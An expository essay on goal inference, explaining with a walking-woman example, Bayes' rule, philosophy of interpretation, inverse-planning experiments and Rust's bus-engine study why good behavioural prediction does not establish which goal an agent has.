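# Why predicting an agent well does not show what its goals are

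## What a good forecast can and cannot show about a goal

A goal-based model predicts what an agent will do by assuming that the agent pursues some goal, given what it believes and how it chooses. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Most everyday explanations of behaviour have this form, as when we say that someone is running because she wants to catch the bus. Much of economics, psychology and AI research also uses this form, with the goal represented as a set of numbers that a computer estimates from recorded behaviour. These models often forecast very well, but a run of good forecasts does not show that a model has the agent's goal right, because two quite different goals can lead to the same behaviour for as long as the agent is observed.

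### The parts of the model

Suppose a woman is walking east along a street that forks ahead, with a bakery on the left branch and a pharmacy on the right. To predict her next step from a goal, an observer has to supply the goal, her beliefs, and a planner that works out what she would do given both.

The usual way to write down a goal is a reward function, which gives a score to each situation or action: a high score for being inside the bakery, say, and a small cost for every step on the way. Her beliefs cover where she takes the bakery to be and whether she expects to find it open. The planner is the procedure that turns goal and beliefs into actions. A perfectly rational planner would always take the best available step. Real walkers drift, stop and go back for their keys, so modellers often prefer softmax choice, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

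P(action) = exp(value of the action) / sum of exp(value) over all available actions

If a step east is worth 3.3 points more than a step in any of the other three directions, its probability is 27/(27 + 3), or 0.9, because exp(3.3) is about 27. The other directions share the remaining 0.1. Repeating the calculation for every situation gives a policy, which is the probability of each action in each situation. An observer can compare this policy with the woman's actual steps.

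The informal version of this procedure is the intentional strategy, described in Dennett's *True Believers* (1981). One treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its position and purposes, works out what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get it. To show how useful this is, Dennett imagines a contest between a human and a Martian physicist who can calculate the motion of every particle. Both observe Mrs Gardner take a telephone call, which makes it plain that someone is coming home within the hour with the boss and will pick up wine on the way. The human predicts at once that a car will pull up and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same forecast only by working through every near-collision on the route. The strategy is usually coarser than this example suggests. In chess it often fails to single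 out one move, but it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

Predicting what an agent will do takes its goal, beliefs and planner together, so inferring the goal from its behavior requires assumptions about the other two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* repeats an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who explained intentional action by pairing a desire with a belief. A cook adds sage to a stew because the cook wants to improve the taste and believes that sage will do so. Adding sage would also fit a cook who wants to spoil the stew and believes that sage will spoil it. Similarly, a woman who takes the right-hand branch of the street may want the pharmacy, or she may want the bakery and be wrong about where it is. The arithmetic that follows assumes that she knows the street and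 makes few mistakes.

### Bayes' rule for goals

Inverse planning means working backwards from actions to the goal that would have made them sensible. Bayes' rule is the natural tool for it. For a goal G,

P(G | actions) = P(actions | G) × P(G) / P(actions)

Here P(G) is how probable the observer thought the goal before watching, and P(actions | G) comes from the policy that the goal yields. When the observer compares two goals, the last term cancels:

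P(A | actions) / P(B | actions) = [P(actions | A) / P(actions | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The first bracket on the right is the likelihood ratio. The observations affect the choice between A and B only through this ratio.

Suppose the woman is going to either the bakery or the pharmacy, and she takes ten steps east before the fork. Each step has probability 0.9 under either goal, so the whole sequence has probability 0.9^10, about 0.35, under both. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and observers keep the odds they started with, whether those were even or four to one in favor of the bakery. Ten thousand more steps on the same stretch would not change those odds.

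The ten steps are still strong evidence against aimless wandering. Someone choosing at random among four directions at each step would produce that sequence with probability 0.25^10, a little under one in a million. Either goal makes the sequence about 366,000 times more likely than wandering does. If the observer had started with equal confidence in the bakery, the pharmacy and aimless wandering, the probability of wandering would now be about one in 730,000, with the rest split equally between the two shops.

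Then she reaches the fork and goes left. Suppose the two branches run close together at first, so a wrong turn adds little to her walk, and the left branch has a probability of 0.9 under model A and 0.1 under model B. If the odds were even before, they are now 9 to 1 in favour of the bakery. If she goes left again the next morning, and nothing suggests that her errand has changed, the odds become 81 to 1.

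So predictive fit is evidence against goals that predict worse, but not for one goal over another that predicts equally well. A figure like 366,000 to 1 is so high mainly because it compares a goal's predictions with chance, which predicts poorly. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) uses a similar ratio to measure goal-directedness. It divides the probability of getting a policy by drawing a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it by the probability of getting the same policy by drawing one at random. A high value is a reason to think that some reward function describes the policy well, but it doesn't show which one.

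Accurate predictions are evidence that a system has any goal at all only if the hypothesis that it has one predicts better than the alternatives. Dennett gives the example of the lectern in the room where he was lecturing. If we assume the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we can predict without error that it will not move. But we knew that beforehand and chose the belief and desire to match. The hypothesis that furniture stays where people put it gives the same observations the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is again 1, and the perfect record is no evidence that the lectern wants anything.

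It is also easy to find rival goals that fit the same behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that a player who is trying to win a tennis match may look just like one who is trying to win it by a certain margin or within a certain time. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Any goal described by a list of conditions can be made more specific by adding another condition, and the same behaviour may satisfy both versions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, but their examples do not seem to support that conclusion. Experiments could answer several of their questions about the mouse, such as whether it would chase a new piece that replaced the old one or go for the cheese in another grid, and the results would favour some of the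 candidate goals over others. The examples do show that watching the mouse in a single maze, without such experiments, is not enough to tell these goals apart.

### Familiar situations and changed ones

To guard against the kind of tailoring that makes the lectern look purposeful, modellers usually fit a model to part of the data and score it on a part they held back. A model that has only memorised the woman's past walks will predict the held-back walks badly. Good accuracy on those walks is therefore evidence that the model has captured a regularity in her behaviour.

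A good forecast is evidence about that regularity in situations of the same kind. If the held-back walks cover the same stretch of street, the bakery model and the pharmacy model will get identical scores and both pass. The test can also mislead when the sample contains a few informative moments, because averaging hides them. Suppose that 99 of a hundred steps lie on the straight and one is the left turn at the fork. The bakery model gives the steps she took an average probability of 90%, and the pharmacy model gives them 89.2%. The gap would be easy to miss on a chart of model performance, but it comes entirely from the left turn, which favors the bakery model by 9 to 1.

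A model that predicts an agent accurately in familiar situations may fail when the situation changes. If someone moves the bakery to the other branch, or shuts it for the day, and tells her, the two goals lead to different actions, so at least one of the models must predict wrongly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that even if an agent is competent and chooses optimally given its own beliefs, its past behaviour only partly determines what it will do in a new environment. An observer can narrow the possibilities to a range, and sometimes rule an action out, but in some cases every action remains possible. This is true even though the observer in the paper already knows what the agent is trying to maximise and lacks only its beliefs about how the world works.

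An observer who only needs to know where the woman will be in one minute can use either model. Which goal the model assigns her starts to matter when someone relies on the forecast after the street has changed.

### What it would mean to have the wrong goal

Suppose the observer settles on the bakery and is mistaken. Philosophers disagree about what the mistake would consist in.

For a realist, a goal is a fact about what drives the agent, whether or not anyone can discover it. Dennett compares this view to how people think about infection. Someone either has the virus or does not, and outsiders can often make a reliable guess. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a strong form of realism. Ten years later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett writes that Fodor would count beliefs and desires as real only if the pattern people see in one another's behaviour also appeared, more cleanly, as a pattern of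 structures in the brain. On a realist view, if the thought of the pharmacy is driving the woman, the bakery model is wrong from her first step, even though every forecast it makes comes true.

An interpretivist takes the goal to be whatever pattern best predicts the agent. This is close to Dennett's position that having a certain belief means being a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief, and he treats desires the same way. Interpretations can still be wrong on this view. Dennett thinks their success or failure is perfectly objective, so he calls himself a mild sort of realist. If a Martian physicist predicted every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, but failed to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market, the Martian would have missed a real pattern. An interpretivist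 can therefore say that the bakery model is wrong if the pharmacy model better predicts the whole range of what the woman does and would do.

This gives interpretivists a reply to the worry that no observation could ever separate some rival goals. If two goals would lead to the same action in every possible situation, including situations that never arise, then on this view they are one goal described in two ways. Such pairs exist, since different reward functions can provably yield the same policy. Davidson made the comparison with temperature. A reading of 32 degrees Fahrenheit does not contradict one of 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody concludes from this that temperature is unreal.

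A realist may answer that two agents could behave identically and still differ internally. Whether we could detect that difference depends on what counts as a situation. Varying only the agents' surroundings might never reveal it. But if altering one of an agent's internal parts also counts as a new situation, a goal that really drives the behaviour should have a detectable effect in some situation.

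In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, including what would have happened to him in other circumstances, and who must work out from these facts what Karl believes and desires. One constraint, a version of the planner, is that whatever Karl does should have the highest expected utility (probability-weighted value) by the beliefs and desires that the interpreter ascribes to him. Lewis presupposes that two Karls alike in all the physical facts could not want different things. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, lists the interpretivist label among the myths about Lewis, though this presupposition may sound like interpretivism. On Elliott's reading, Lewis took beliefs and desires to be inner states that occupy the causal roles common sense assigns to them.

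Lewis would not have accepted the interpretivist's reply as it stands either. In his later work, as Elliott reconstructs it, an assignment of beliefs and desires fits Karl only if it makes sense of what he would do after any course of evidence, not just what he did. Lewis thought this still left the assignment badly underdetermined, so he broke the ties with presumptions about what people can intelligibly want. These rule out a basic desire for a saucer of mud, even though it might fit Karl's behavior well when paired with strange enough beliefs. The presumptions resemble the prior odds in Bayes' rule, which decide between two hypotheses when the likelihood ratio is 1. But an observer's prior is a guess about Karl, whereas Lewis took the presumptions to be part of what makes a state the desire that it is. He was confident that enough constraints would remove the underdetermination, though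 he offered this as a creed and gave no proof. He wrote in 1974 that if anyone proved that two quite different solutions met all the known constraints perfectly, he would infer that a constraint was still missing.

Dennett takes the opposite view in *Real Patterns*, where he imagines two interpreters, Brown and Jones, who bet many times on what a woman named Ella will do. They mostly agree. When they disagree, sometimes Brown wins and sometimes Jones does. Each dismisses his misses as noise, and there may be no pattern in the wins that either could learn from. Dennett holds that there may then be no deeper fact that makes one of them right about Ella's real beliefs and desires, even though their interpretations yield substantially different predictions. He therefore rejects Davidson's comparison with temperature, since Fahrenheit and Celsius never lead to different bets. The case requires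 Brown and Jones to do equally well over the long run. The example of the woman in the street doesn't meet this condition if she goes left on nine mornings out of ten, because the pharmacy model then falls far behind.

Realists and interpretivists agree in practice that a limited sample does not show which goal an agent has. A realist will say that ten steps east are compatible with either errand. An interpretivist will say that the best pattern is the one that predicts her most widely, and that ten steps do not reveal which pattern that is. Dennett thinks that, for human beings, radically different but equally good interpretations are a negligible worry in practice. He borrows an analogy from the computer scientist John McCarthy, that the longer a coded message is, the smaller the chance that two unrelated decipherings will both make sense of it. Dennett's discussion of thermostats suggests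 that the variety of the evidence matters too. A simple thermostat's control unit could equally well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to read its states as being about heat. If it had more ways of sensing the room and responding to the cold, fewer alternative readings would fit. People have an enormous number of such connections to the world, which is probably why Dennett's optimism is reasonable for a whole human life. It is not reasonable for a narrow record of one, however long. Watching her walk the same stretch of street for another hundred mornings would add little evidence about her errand, but watching her on a morning when the bakery is shut could help distinguish the two.

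## People guessing the goals of moving figures

People see goals in the movements of simple shapes from infancy. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, describe an experiment in which the psychologists Gergely, Csibra and colleagues showed infants a coloured circle jumping over an obstacle to reach another object. After the experimenters moved the obstacle out of the way, the infants looked longer when the circle kept to its curved path than when it went straight. Psychologists treat longer looking as a sign of surprise. A second group of infants, who had watched the circle make the same curved jump with nothing in its way, looked equally long at both paths.

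If an obstacle is in the way, the goal of reaching the object is enough to explain the circle's curved path, and that goal predicts a straight path once the obstacle is gone. If the circle takes the curved path with no obstacle there, its goal might be just to reach the object, or to reach it by that particular curve. The second group of infants seems not to have ruled out either goal.

Looking times are too coarse to show how observers weigh one goal against another. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) asked adults for numerical judgements about similar figures and compared their answers with the predictions of four computer models. The results are some of the best evidence that people infer goals by something like inverse planning. They also show that a model can match people's judgements closely without being right about the figure's goal.

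### The mazes and the four models

In the first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, shown as a room seen from above. Letters marked three possible goals, with A in the upper right corner, B in the lower right and C in one of four places. A wall extended up from the bottom edge. In some mazes it was solid, so the dot had to go round the top, and in others it had a gap in the middle. The researchers told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, each moving towards a goal. The animation paused partway along the path, and participants chose the most likely goal and rated the other two relative to it. The researchers then rescaled the ratings to add up to 1. The experiment used 99 of these displays.

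The second experiment, also with 16 participants, used the same mazes. Participants saw a long stretch of path and judged which letter the alien had in mind at an earlier, marked point. In the third experiment, 23 participants predicted which route a figure would take from a new starting point.

All the models use the same kind of planner. Each step carries a small penalty until the figure reaches its goal, so the best plan is the shortest path, and softmax choice allows some deviation from it. The models differ in the goals they allow. The fixed-goal model (M1) gives the figure one destination for the whole path. The changing-goal model (M2) adds a probability that the figure switches destination after any step. The subgoal model (M3) lets the figure pass through an intermediate square on the way to its destination. The last-movement rule (H) uses only the latest step and favours whichever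 letter that step approached. It is equivalent to the changing-goal model with the switching probability set to 1, which makes every earlier step irrelevant.

A model that allows fewer kinds of goal has to attribute more of a figure's movement to error. If a dot makes a detour, the fixed-goal model can explain the extra steps only as mistakes. In the first experiment, it therefore matched people's guesses best when it treated the figures as very erratic, while the other three models did best when they treated them as more reliable.

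The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together. The researchers tuned each model's settings to fit the judgements and used cross-validation to guard against overfitting.

| Model | Experiment 1: goal at the pause | Experiment 2: goal at an earlier moment | Experiment 3: future path |
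|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal (M1) | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals (M2) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals (M3) | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only (H) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The changing-goal model did best in the first two experiments and the subgoal model in the third. The fixed-goal and subgoal models scored low in the second experiment because people's answers changed from point to point along the path. In both models the final destination stays the same throughout, so given the whole path, they produce the same answer for every point on it.

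The last-movement rule's result of 0.96 in the first experiment is more surprising. The rule uses only the dot's latest step, yet its result is within 0.01 of the best model's.

### Two steps that separated the models

Baker and colleagues found that the four models made similar predictions on most trials. When a dot follows the shortest path to one letter, its latest step points to the same letter as its whole history, and allowing for changes of mind or subgoals makes no difference. In the first experiment, the models differed mainly at steps 10 and 11 in the mazes with a gap in the wall. These trials accounted for all of the last-movement rule's outliers and most of the outliers for the fixed-goal and subgoal models.

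Suppose a dot ignores the gap and goes round the top of the wall. At step 10 its latest moves suit A and B equally well, but its earlier moves favour A, because a dot heading for B could have taken a shorter path through the gap. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B at this point. So did the three models that take the whole path into account, but the last-movement rule rated A and B about equally likely.

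In some of these displays, the dot then turned towards B at step 11. People, the changing-goal model and the last-movement rule all switched to B at once. The subgoal model shifted only weakly towards B. The fixed-goal model still favoured A, because a single step could not outweigh the evidence from the detour.

A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose a dot is heading to either A or B, and after step 10 an observer is 95% sure it is heading to A. Step 11 is nine times as probable if the dot is heading to B. If the goal cannot change, Bayes' rule still gives A a probability of 68%. Now suppose there is a one in four chance that the dot picks its destination again just before step 11, with A and B equally likely. The probability of A then falls to about 84% before the observer sees step 11. After the observer sees it, the probability of B is 64%. An observer who forgets everything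 before step 11 starts from even odds and ends up 90% sure of B.

The last-movement rule fails at step 10 and the fixed-goal model at step 11, while the changing-goal model matches people at both. These failures barely show in the overall correlations, which differ by only 0.01. Similarly, only one of the woman's hundred steps, her turn at the fork, gave any evidence about her errand.

### Agreement with people and the figure's real goal

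These correlations measure how closely a model's guesses about the figures' goals match people's guesses, not how often either set of guesses is right.

The dots had no goals of their own. The researchers made each path by choosing a letter as the dot's destination and, if the wall had a gap, choosing whether the dot went through it or round the top. A dot that went round the wall and ended up at B therefore had B as its assigned destination from the start. At step 10, people thought A was the more likely destination. This guess was sensible but wrong, and a model scored higher by making the same mistake. Under the changing-goal model, the turn at step 11 was then probably a change of goal, although the researchers' method included no such changes.

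In the first experiment, the changing-goal model best matched people's answers with a switching probability of 0.25. In the second, the best match required a probability of 0.65 and a figure that moved more erratically. The paths cannot explain this difference, because both experiments used the same ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that judging the past may have been harder, and that the instructions may have had an effect. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go.

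The researchers also calculated how probable the figures' paths were under each model, without using people's judgements. In each experiment, the model that best matched people's judgements also gave the paths the highest probability, so participants may have assumed whichever kind of goal best explained what they saw. The two measures ranked the other models differently. In the first experiment, the last-movement rule was second best at matching people's judgements but gave the paths the lowest probability of the four models.

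The probability a model gives the paths is also a measure of predictive fit, so the model that scores highest need not describe how the researchers made them. In the first experiment, the changing-goal model scored 9.7 log units higher than the subgoal model, or roughly 16,000 to 1 in natural logarithms. Yet a recipe like "go to B by way of the top of the wall" looks at least as much like a subgoal as a change of mind. The subgoal model may have scored lower because it spreads its prior over every square in the grid, which gives any particular stopping point a low probability.

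### Predicting a path from a new starting point

A model with enough subgoals can fit any path, because it can place a subgoal wherever the figure turns. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone whose route home wanders slightly. Perhaps the person wanted to stop at the market one day and the post office the next, or perhaps the deviations mean nothing. A detour to the same spot from several different starting points would be much stronger evidence of a subgoal.

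The earlier study by Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way. Sixteen observers were told that an animated mouse usually took a fairly direct path, then watched it run across a box to a piece of cheese. In one condition the mouse ran fairly directly to the cheese from four starting points, and each route happened to pass through the same unmarked spot in the middle of the box. In the other condition the first run was identical, but on the next three the mouse went out of its way to reach that spot before turning to the cheese. Every run in both conditions was therefore consistent with the goal of getting the cheese and with the goal of getting it by way of the spot.

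After each run, the observers rated how likely the mouse was to take a direct or an indirect route from a new starting point. After the first run, they leaned towards the direct route in both conditions. With each detour, they became more confident that the mouse would take the indirect route. When the mouse ran directly, they continued to expect the direct route, even though the more complicated goal still fitted everything they had seen.

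Under Bayes' rule, we would expect this from observers who start out favouring simple goals. Suppose they think the simple goal is 100 times as likely as the complicated one, and each detour is ten times as probable under the complicated goal. The first run fits both goals equally well, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favour of the simple goal. The first detour reduces them to 10 to 1, and the second makes them even. After the third, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the complicated goal.

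The third experiment of 2009 extended this design by varying how far the figure went out of its way, whether a wall explained the detour, and whether all the paths bent at the same place. People inferred a subgoal when the figure repeatedly detoured to the same spot with no wall to explain it, and longer detours persuaded them more. They did not infer one when a wall explained the detour or when the paths bent at different places.

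The subgoal model's predictions matched people's ratings best, with a correlation of 0.96. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route, so its predictions had almost no relation to the ratings. The changing-goal model and the last-movement rule needed an extension to make predictions for a new starting point, and even then their correlation reached only 0.54. Both treat a detour as a change of goal, so they predict more changes at arbitrary moments on the next trip. Someone who had chosen the changing-goal model for its correlation of 0.97 in the first experiment would have predicted people's expectations badly in this one.

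A new starting point changes the environment, and goals that had fitted the same first path implied different routes from there. But no figure ever set off from the new starting point, so the researchers could compare the models only with what people expected the figure to do.

### Figures whose goal is known

Researchers still often judge models of goal inference by how well they agree with people. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), for example, reports a correlation of 0.88 between its model and people's inferences about goals and actions, higher than for any alternative it tested. To find out whether such inferences are correct, researchers need a figure whose goal they have fixed in advance.

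*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. A figure moves through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems, and the observer has to work out which one it wants. Some gems are behind locked doors. Each key works only once, so a figure that uses a key too early can lose its chance to reach the gem it wants.

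The study compared two planners. The softmax model works out how good every situation is for reaching each gem, then applies softmax choice to the figure's actions. Its figures can make a wrong move, but they always foresee the consequences of a move. The bounded planner searches only a limited number of possibilities before acting, carries out the partial plan, and then searches again. In this maze, its search uses a rough estimate of distance that ignores locked doors, so the planner may head straight for a gem without first collecting the keys it will need.

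Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, used the same puzzle to study how people handle such mistakes. They designed 16 paths, recruited 20 participants and analysed the answers of 18. Participants earned more when they gave a higher probability to the true gem, which gave them a reason to be right rather than just agree with one another.

On one path the figure wants the red gem, which lies behind two doors. It should collect two more keys first, but it spends the key it has on the first door and gets stuck at the second. People recognised red as the goal as soon as the first door opened, at the eighth step, although they could see that the figure would never reach it. The bounded planner made the same inference. The softmax model instead lowered the probability of red and raised that of yellow, which had become the only gem the figure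 could reach without a key.

The softmax model goes wrong here because it assumes the figure knows what the key is for. A figure that wanted red and understood the maze would almost never waste the key, since doing so puts red out of reach for good. For a figure that wanted yellow, opening the door would only add a few steps. Suppose the softmax model gives opening the door a probability of 0.02 if the goal is red and 0.10 if it is yellow. The likelihood ratio is then 5 to 1 in favour of yellow, the wrong goal. A planner that looks only a little way ahead might open the door with probability 0.6 if it wanted red and 0.1 if it wanted yellow, which gives 6 to 1 in favour of red. These numbers are only illustrative, but the same action can count for or against a goal depending on the assumed planner.

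Assuming softmax choice can also make a model discount evidence about a goal. In a pilot study with eight people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues included a path on which the figure turns back to fetch a key it has missed. People took this as evidence that the figure wanted the blue gem. The softmax model still rated the yellow gem as more likely, because it treats undoing a few steps as noise. Across the ten paths in the pilot, the correlation with people's judgements was 0.89 for the bounded planner and 0.51 for the softmax model.

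In the study by Alanqary and colleagues, the bounded planner's guesses had an overall correlation of 0.87 with people's, but the softmax model did slightly better on paths where the figure took a few false steps. The softmax model also did well on short planning mistakes in a second task, in which a figure stacked lettered blocks to spell a word. The researchers think a mistake that takes only one or two moves to correct looks much like a slip. The softmax model did worse when the figure was confused about the goal itself. After a figure trying to spell "pear" had stacked "paer", people still chose "pear", while the softmax model rated "reap" as more likely because it was fewer moves away.

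Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested how often each model ranked the true gem first, using a separate set of simulated paths. A quarter of the way along, the bounded planner did so in 74% of cases and the softmax model in 44%. Three quarters of the way along, the softmax model was slightly ahead, at 80% against 74%, even though it agreed much less with people's guesses. However, it gave the true gem a lower probability on average than the bounded planner did (0.42 against 0.61).

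The test gave each method an advantage. The researchers generated the imperfect paths with the bounded planner, which helped it. They gave the softmax model the observed paths in advance, because it could not otherwise compute usable plans in so large a maze. In a further check, they used paths made by five people, whose way of planning nobody had specified. The bounded planner ranked the true gem first 79% of the time after seeing three quarters of a path, so it approximated these people's planning reasonably well in this puzzle.

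### Changing what a simulated pedestrian believes or wants

A model may also need to predict what someone would do if their beliefs or desires were different. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, using simulated pedestrians whose minds they could inspect and alter. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean working out what others believe and want.

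The pedestrians walk among 24 places in six categories, such as food, study and exercise. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and a set of beliefs about which places are open. All the places are open, so any belief that one is closed is false. For each trip, the simulator draws a category according to the pedestrian's preferences, then draws a place in that category that the pedestrian believes is open. It sends the pedestrian there by a route that is nearly the shortest.

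The researchers trained a neural network on 2,040 trips labeled with the correct preferences, beliefs and destinations. During testing, the network receives only the paths. It estimates the pedestrian's preferences from ten past trips, and the pedestrian's beliefs from those ten plus five recent ones. It then predicts the destination from these estimates and the current path.

With half the path visible, the network predicted the correct destination 36.3% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing among 24 places. Its accuracy rose to 58.5% with 90% of the path visible, then fell to 55.6% with all of it. The researchers attributed the drop to the network's design, which averages over every step and so reduces the influence of the last one.

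These scores are little evidence of whether the network gets the pedestrians' beliefs right. Doering and colleagues trained another version with no representation of beliefs, and on average its accuracy at predicting destinations was within one percentage point of the full network's. Pedestrians believed that at most five of the 24 places were closed, so their beliefs seldom affected where they went. Only the full network can represent the question of what a pedestrian would do if it thought the library was closed.

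To test how well the full network answers such questions, the researchers stopped each trip halfway and changed either the pedestrian's beliefs or its desires. They made the same change to the network's estimates and had it predict a new destination. Separately, the simulator drew a new destination for the altered pedestrian. The two destinations matched exactly in only 6 to 22% of cases, depending on the condition. The simulator's choice was among the network's top five in 33 to 47% of cases, well above chance. The highest rates of exact agreement, 18 and 22%, came from changing desires in a version of the task where pedestrians believed many more places were closed. In the original version, which produced the 36.3% figure, exact agreement was between 8 and 10%.

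The 36% in the ordinary test and the 9% in the altered test measure different kinds of accuracy. In the ordinary test, the pedestrian is already walking towards the destination that the network has to name, so half a path is evidence about the answer. In the altered test, that half path leads towards the old destination. The simulator draws the new one afterwards, so nothing the network has seen depends on which destination is drawn.

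The draw also limits how well any observer could do. Suppose a pedestrian is walking to one of four cafés, and the researchers make it believe that café is closed. If it likes the other three equally, the simulator picks one of them at random, and even someone who knew everything about the pedestrian's mind would guess correctly only a third of the time. A low rate of exact agreement can therefore reflect chance in the simulator as well as errors in the network. The top-five score is less affected by this chance when several destinations remain plausible.

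However, chance does not seem to explain the whole shortfall. In the original version of the task, when the network was made to treat the current destination as closed, the probability it gave to that destination rose very slightly on average. A network that used the belief properly should have lowered that probability.

A second test was closer to the ordinary one. The simulator altered the pedestrian's mental state, picked a new destination and had the pedestrian walk there from the original starting point. The test left the network's own estimates unaltered and showed it the first half of the new path, which gave it evidence about the new destination. The network still named the right destination only 10 to 18% of the time, and included it in its top five guesses 46 to 59% of the time. The pedestrian's past trips may have misled the network, since they would still reflect the pedestrian's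 preferences and beliefs from before the change.

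## Rewards estimated from observed choices

Doering and colleagues could train their network on the pedestrians' true preferences because they had built the simulator, but economists who study real people can observe only their choices. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) tried to infer how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, perceived his costs. Rust used ten years of Zurcher's decisions about when to replace a bus's engine.

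### One bus manager, two models

Each month, Zurcher could keep the engine in each of 104 buses or replace it with a rebuilt one. Keeping an engine avoided the price of a replacement, but running costs and the risk of a breakdown grew with mileage. Rust had no records of the running costs, or of how much goodwill Zurcher thought the company lost when a bus broke down, so he combined them into a single unknown cost that depends on the miles since the last replacement and estimated it from Zurcher's decisions. The reward in this model is the negative of the month's total cost.

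The discount factor β, which is at least 0 and less than 1, determines how much later months matter to Zurcher. A cost of $100 next month counts as β × $100 today, and the same cost two months away counts as β² × $100. Rust compared a forward-looking model (β = 0.9999) with a myopic one (β = 0). Leaving chance aside, a myopic manager replaces an engine only when this month's extra running cost exceeds the price of a replacement. A forward-looking manager also counts savings in later months, so he may replace the engine when this month's extra cost is still far below that price.

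The two models can still produce much the same decisions, because their different cost estimates compensate for how differently they weigh the future. For the newer buses, the coefficient for how fast running costs rise with mileage was 4.8 in the forward-looking model and 109.9 in the myopic one.

The forward-looking model fitted somewhat better. In Rust's estimates for the newer buses, its log-likelihood was −2,708.4, compared with −2,710.7 for the myopic model, which makes the recorded data about 11 times more probable under the forward-looking model. For the buses bought in 1975, the ratio was about 6.5 to 1. If Zurcher had been myopic, gaps at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time for the newer buses and 5% for the older ones. With all the buses pooled, the ratio rises to about 600 to 1, and Rust concluded that the data clearly reject the myopic model. *Was Harold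 Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2023) corrected a small error in how the original code recorded mileage after a replacement and reported almost the same test results.

The pooled figure assumes that both kinds of bus have the same costs. Rust's tests rejected that assumption, so the separate ratios are the better guide. They are modest, given that each is based on roughly 4,000 monthly decisions, and they depend on the shape Rust assumed for the cost curve. The table gives the likelihood ratios in favour of the forward-looking model for several shapes, calculated from his log-likelihoods.

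| Assumed cost curve | Newer buses | 1975 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic (climbs ever more steeply) | 241 | 5,430 |
| Linear | 10.6 | 6.5 |
| Square root (climbs ever more slowly) | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Quadratic | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Cubic | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Any function of mileage | 1 | 1 |

The more shapes the cost curve is allowed to take, the less evidence the decisions provide for foresight. If it can take any shape, the two models fit equally well. Rust explains in a footnote that nobody can infer the discount factor from choices without prior knowledge of the form of the reward. Economists say that the discount factor is then not identified, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not rule out other values.

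Rust did have prior knowledge, because Zurcher told him that running costs rise very slowly. The myopic model fits Zurcher's choices only if these costs rise implausibly fast. Rust also asked Zurcher which of several curves best described how likely he was to replace an engine at each mileage. Zurcher chose curves that level off at 7 or 8% a month after 350,000 miles, whereas the myopic model's curve for the 1975 buses passes 20% by 450,000. Zurcher's recorded decisions could not show which model was right because Rust had very few observations beyond 300,000 miles. So there are good reasons to think Zurcher looked ahead, but most of them come from outside the record of his choices.

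It matters which model is right if the price of an engine changes. At the actual price of $4,343 for parts, both models forecast the same number of replacements a year for the 1975 buses, and Rust notes that the estimation method guarantees this. At lower prices the myopic model forecasts more replacements than the forward-looking one, and at higher prices it forecasts fewer. Prices barely changed during the years Rust studied, so all the observations are near the price where the two forecasts agree. Rust describes the myopic forecasts as too high at low prices and too low at high ones, but this treats the forward-looking model as correct, and the data include no large price change that could test either model.

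### The soft Bellman equation

Both of Rust's models solve the same equation with different values of β. It links what an action brings now to what it makes possible later. Let s be a situation, a an action and s' the situation that follows, and let E stand for the average over the situations that might follow. With rewards in units that make the softmax scale 1,

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[V(s')]

V(s) = log of the sum of exp(Q(s,a)) over all available actions

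Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the value of being in s. Together the two lines form the soft Bellman equation. An ordinary Bellman equation sets V(s) to the value of the best action. The soft version uses a smoothed maximum, which stays close to the best value but also increases with the values of the other actions. With two actions, V(s) is barely above 10 if their values are 10 and 0, and about 10.7 if both are 10.

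Softmax choice then gives the policy:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / exp(V(s))

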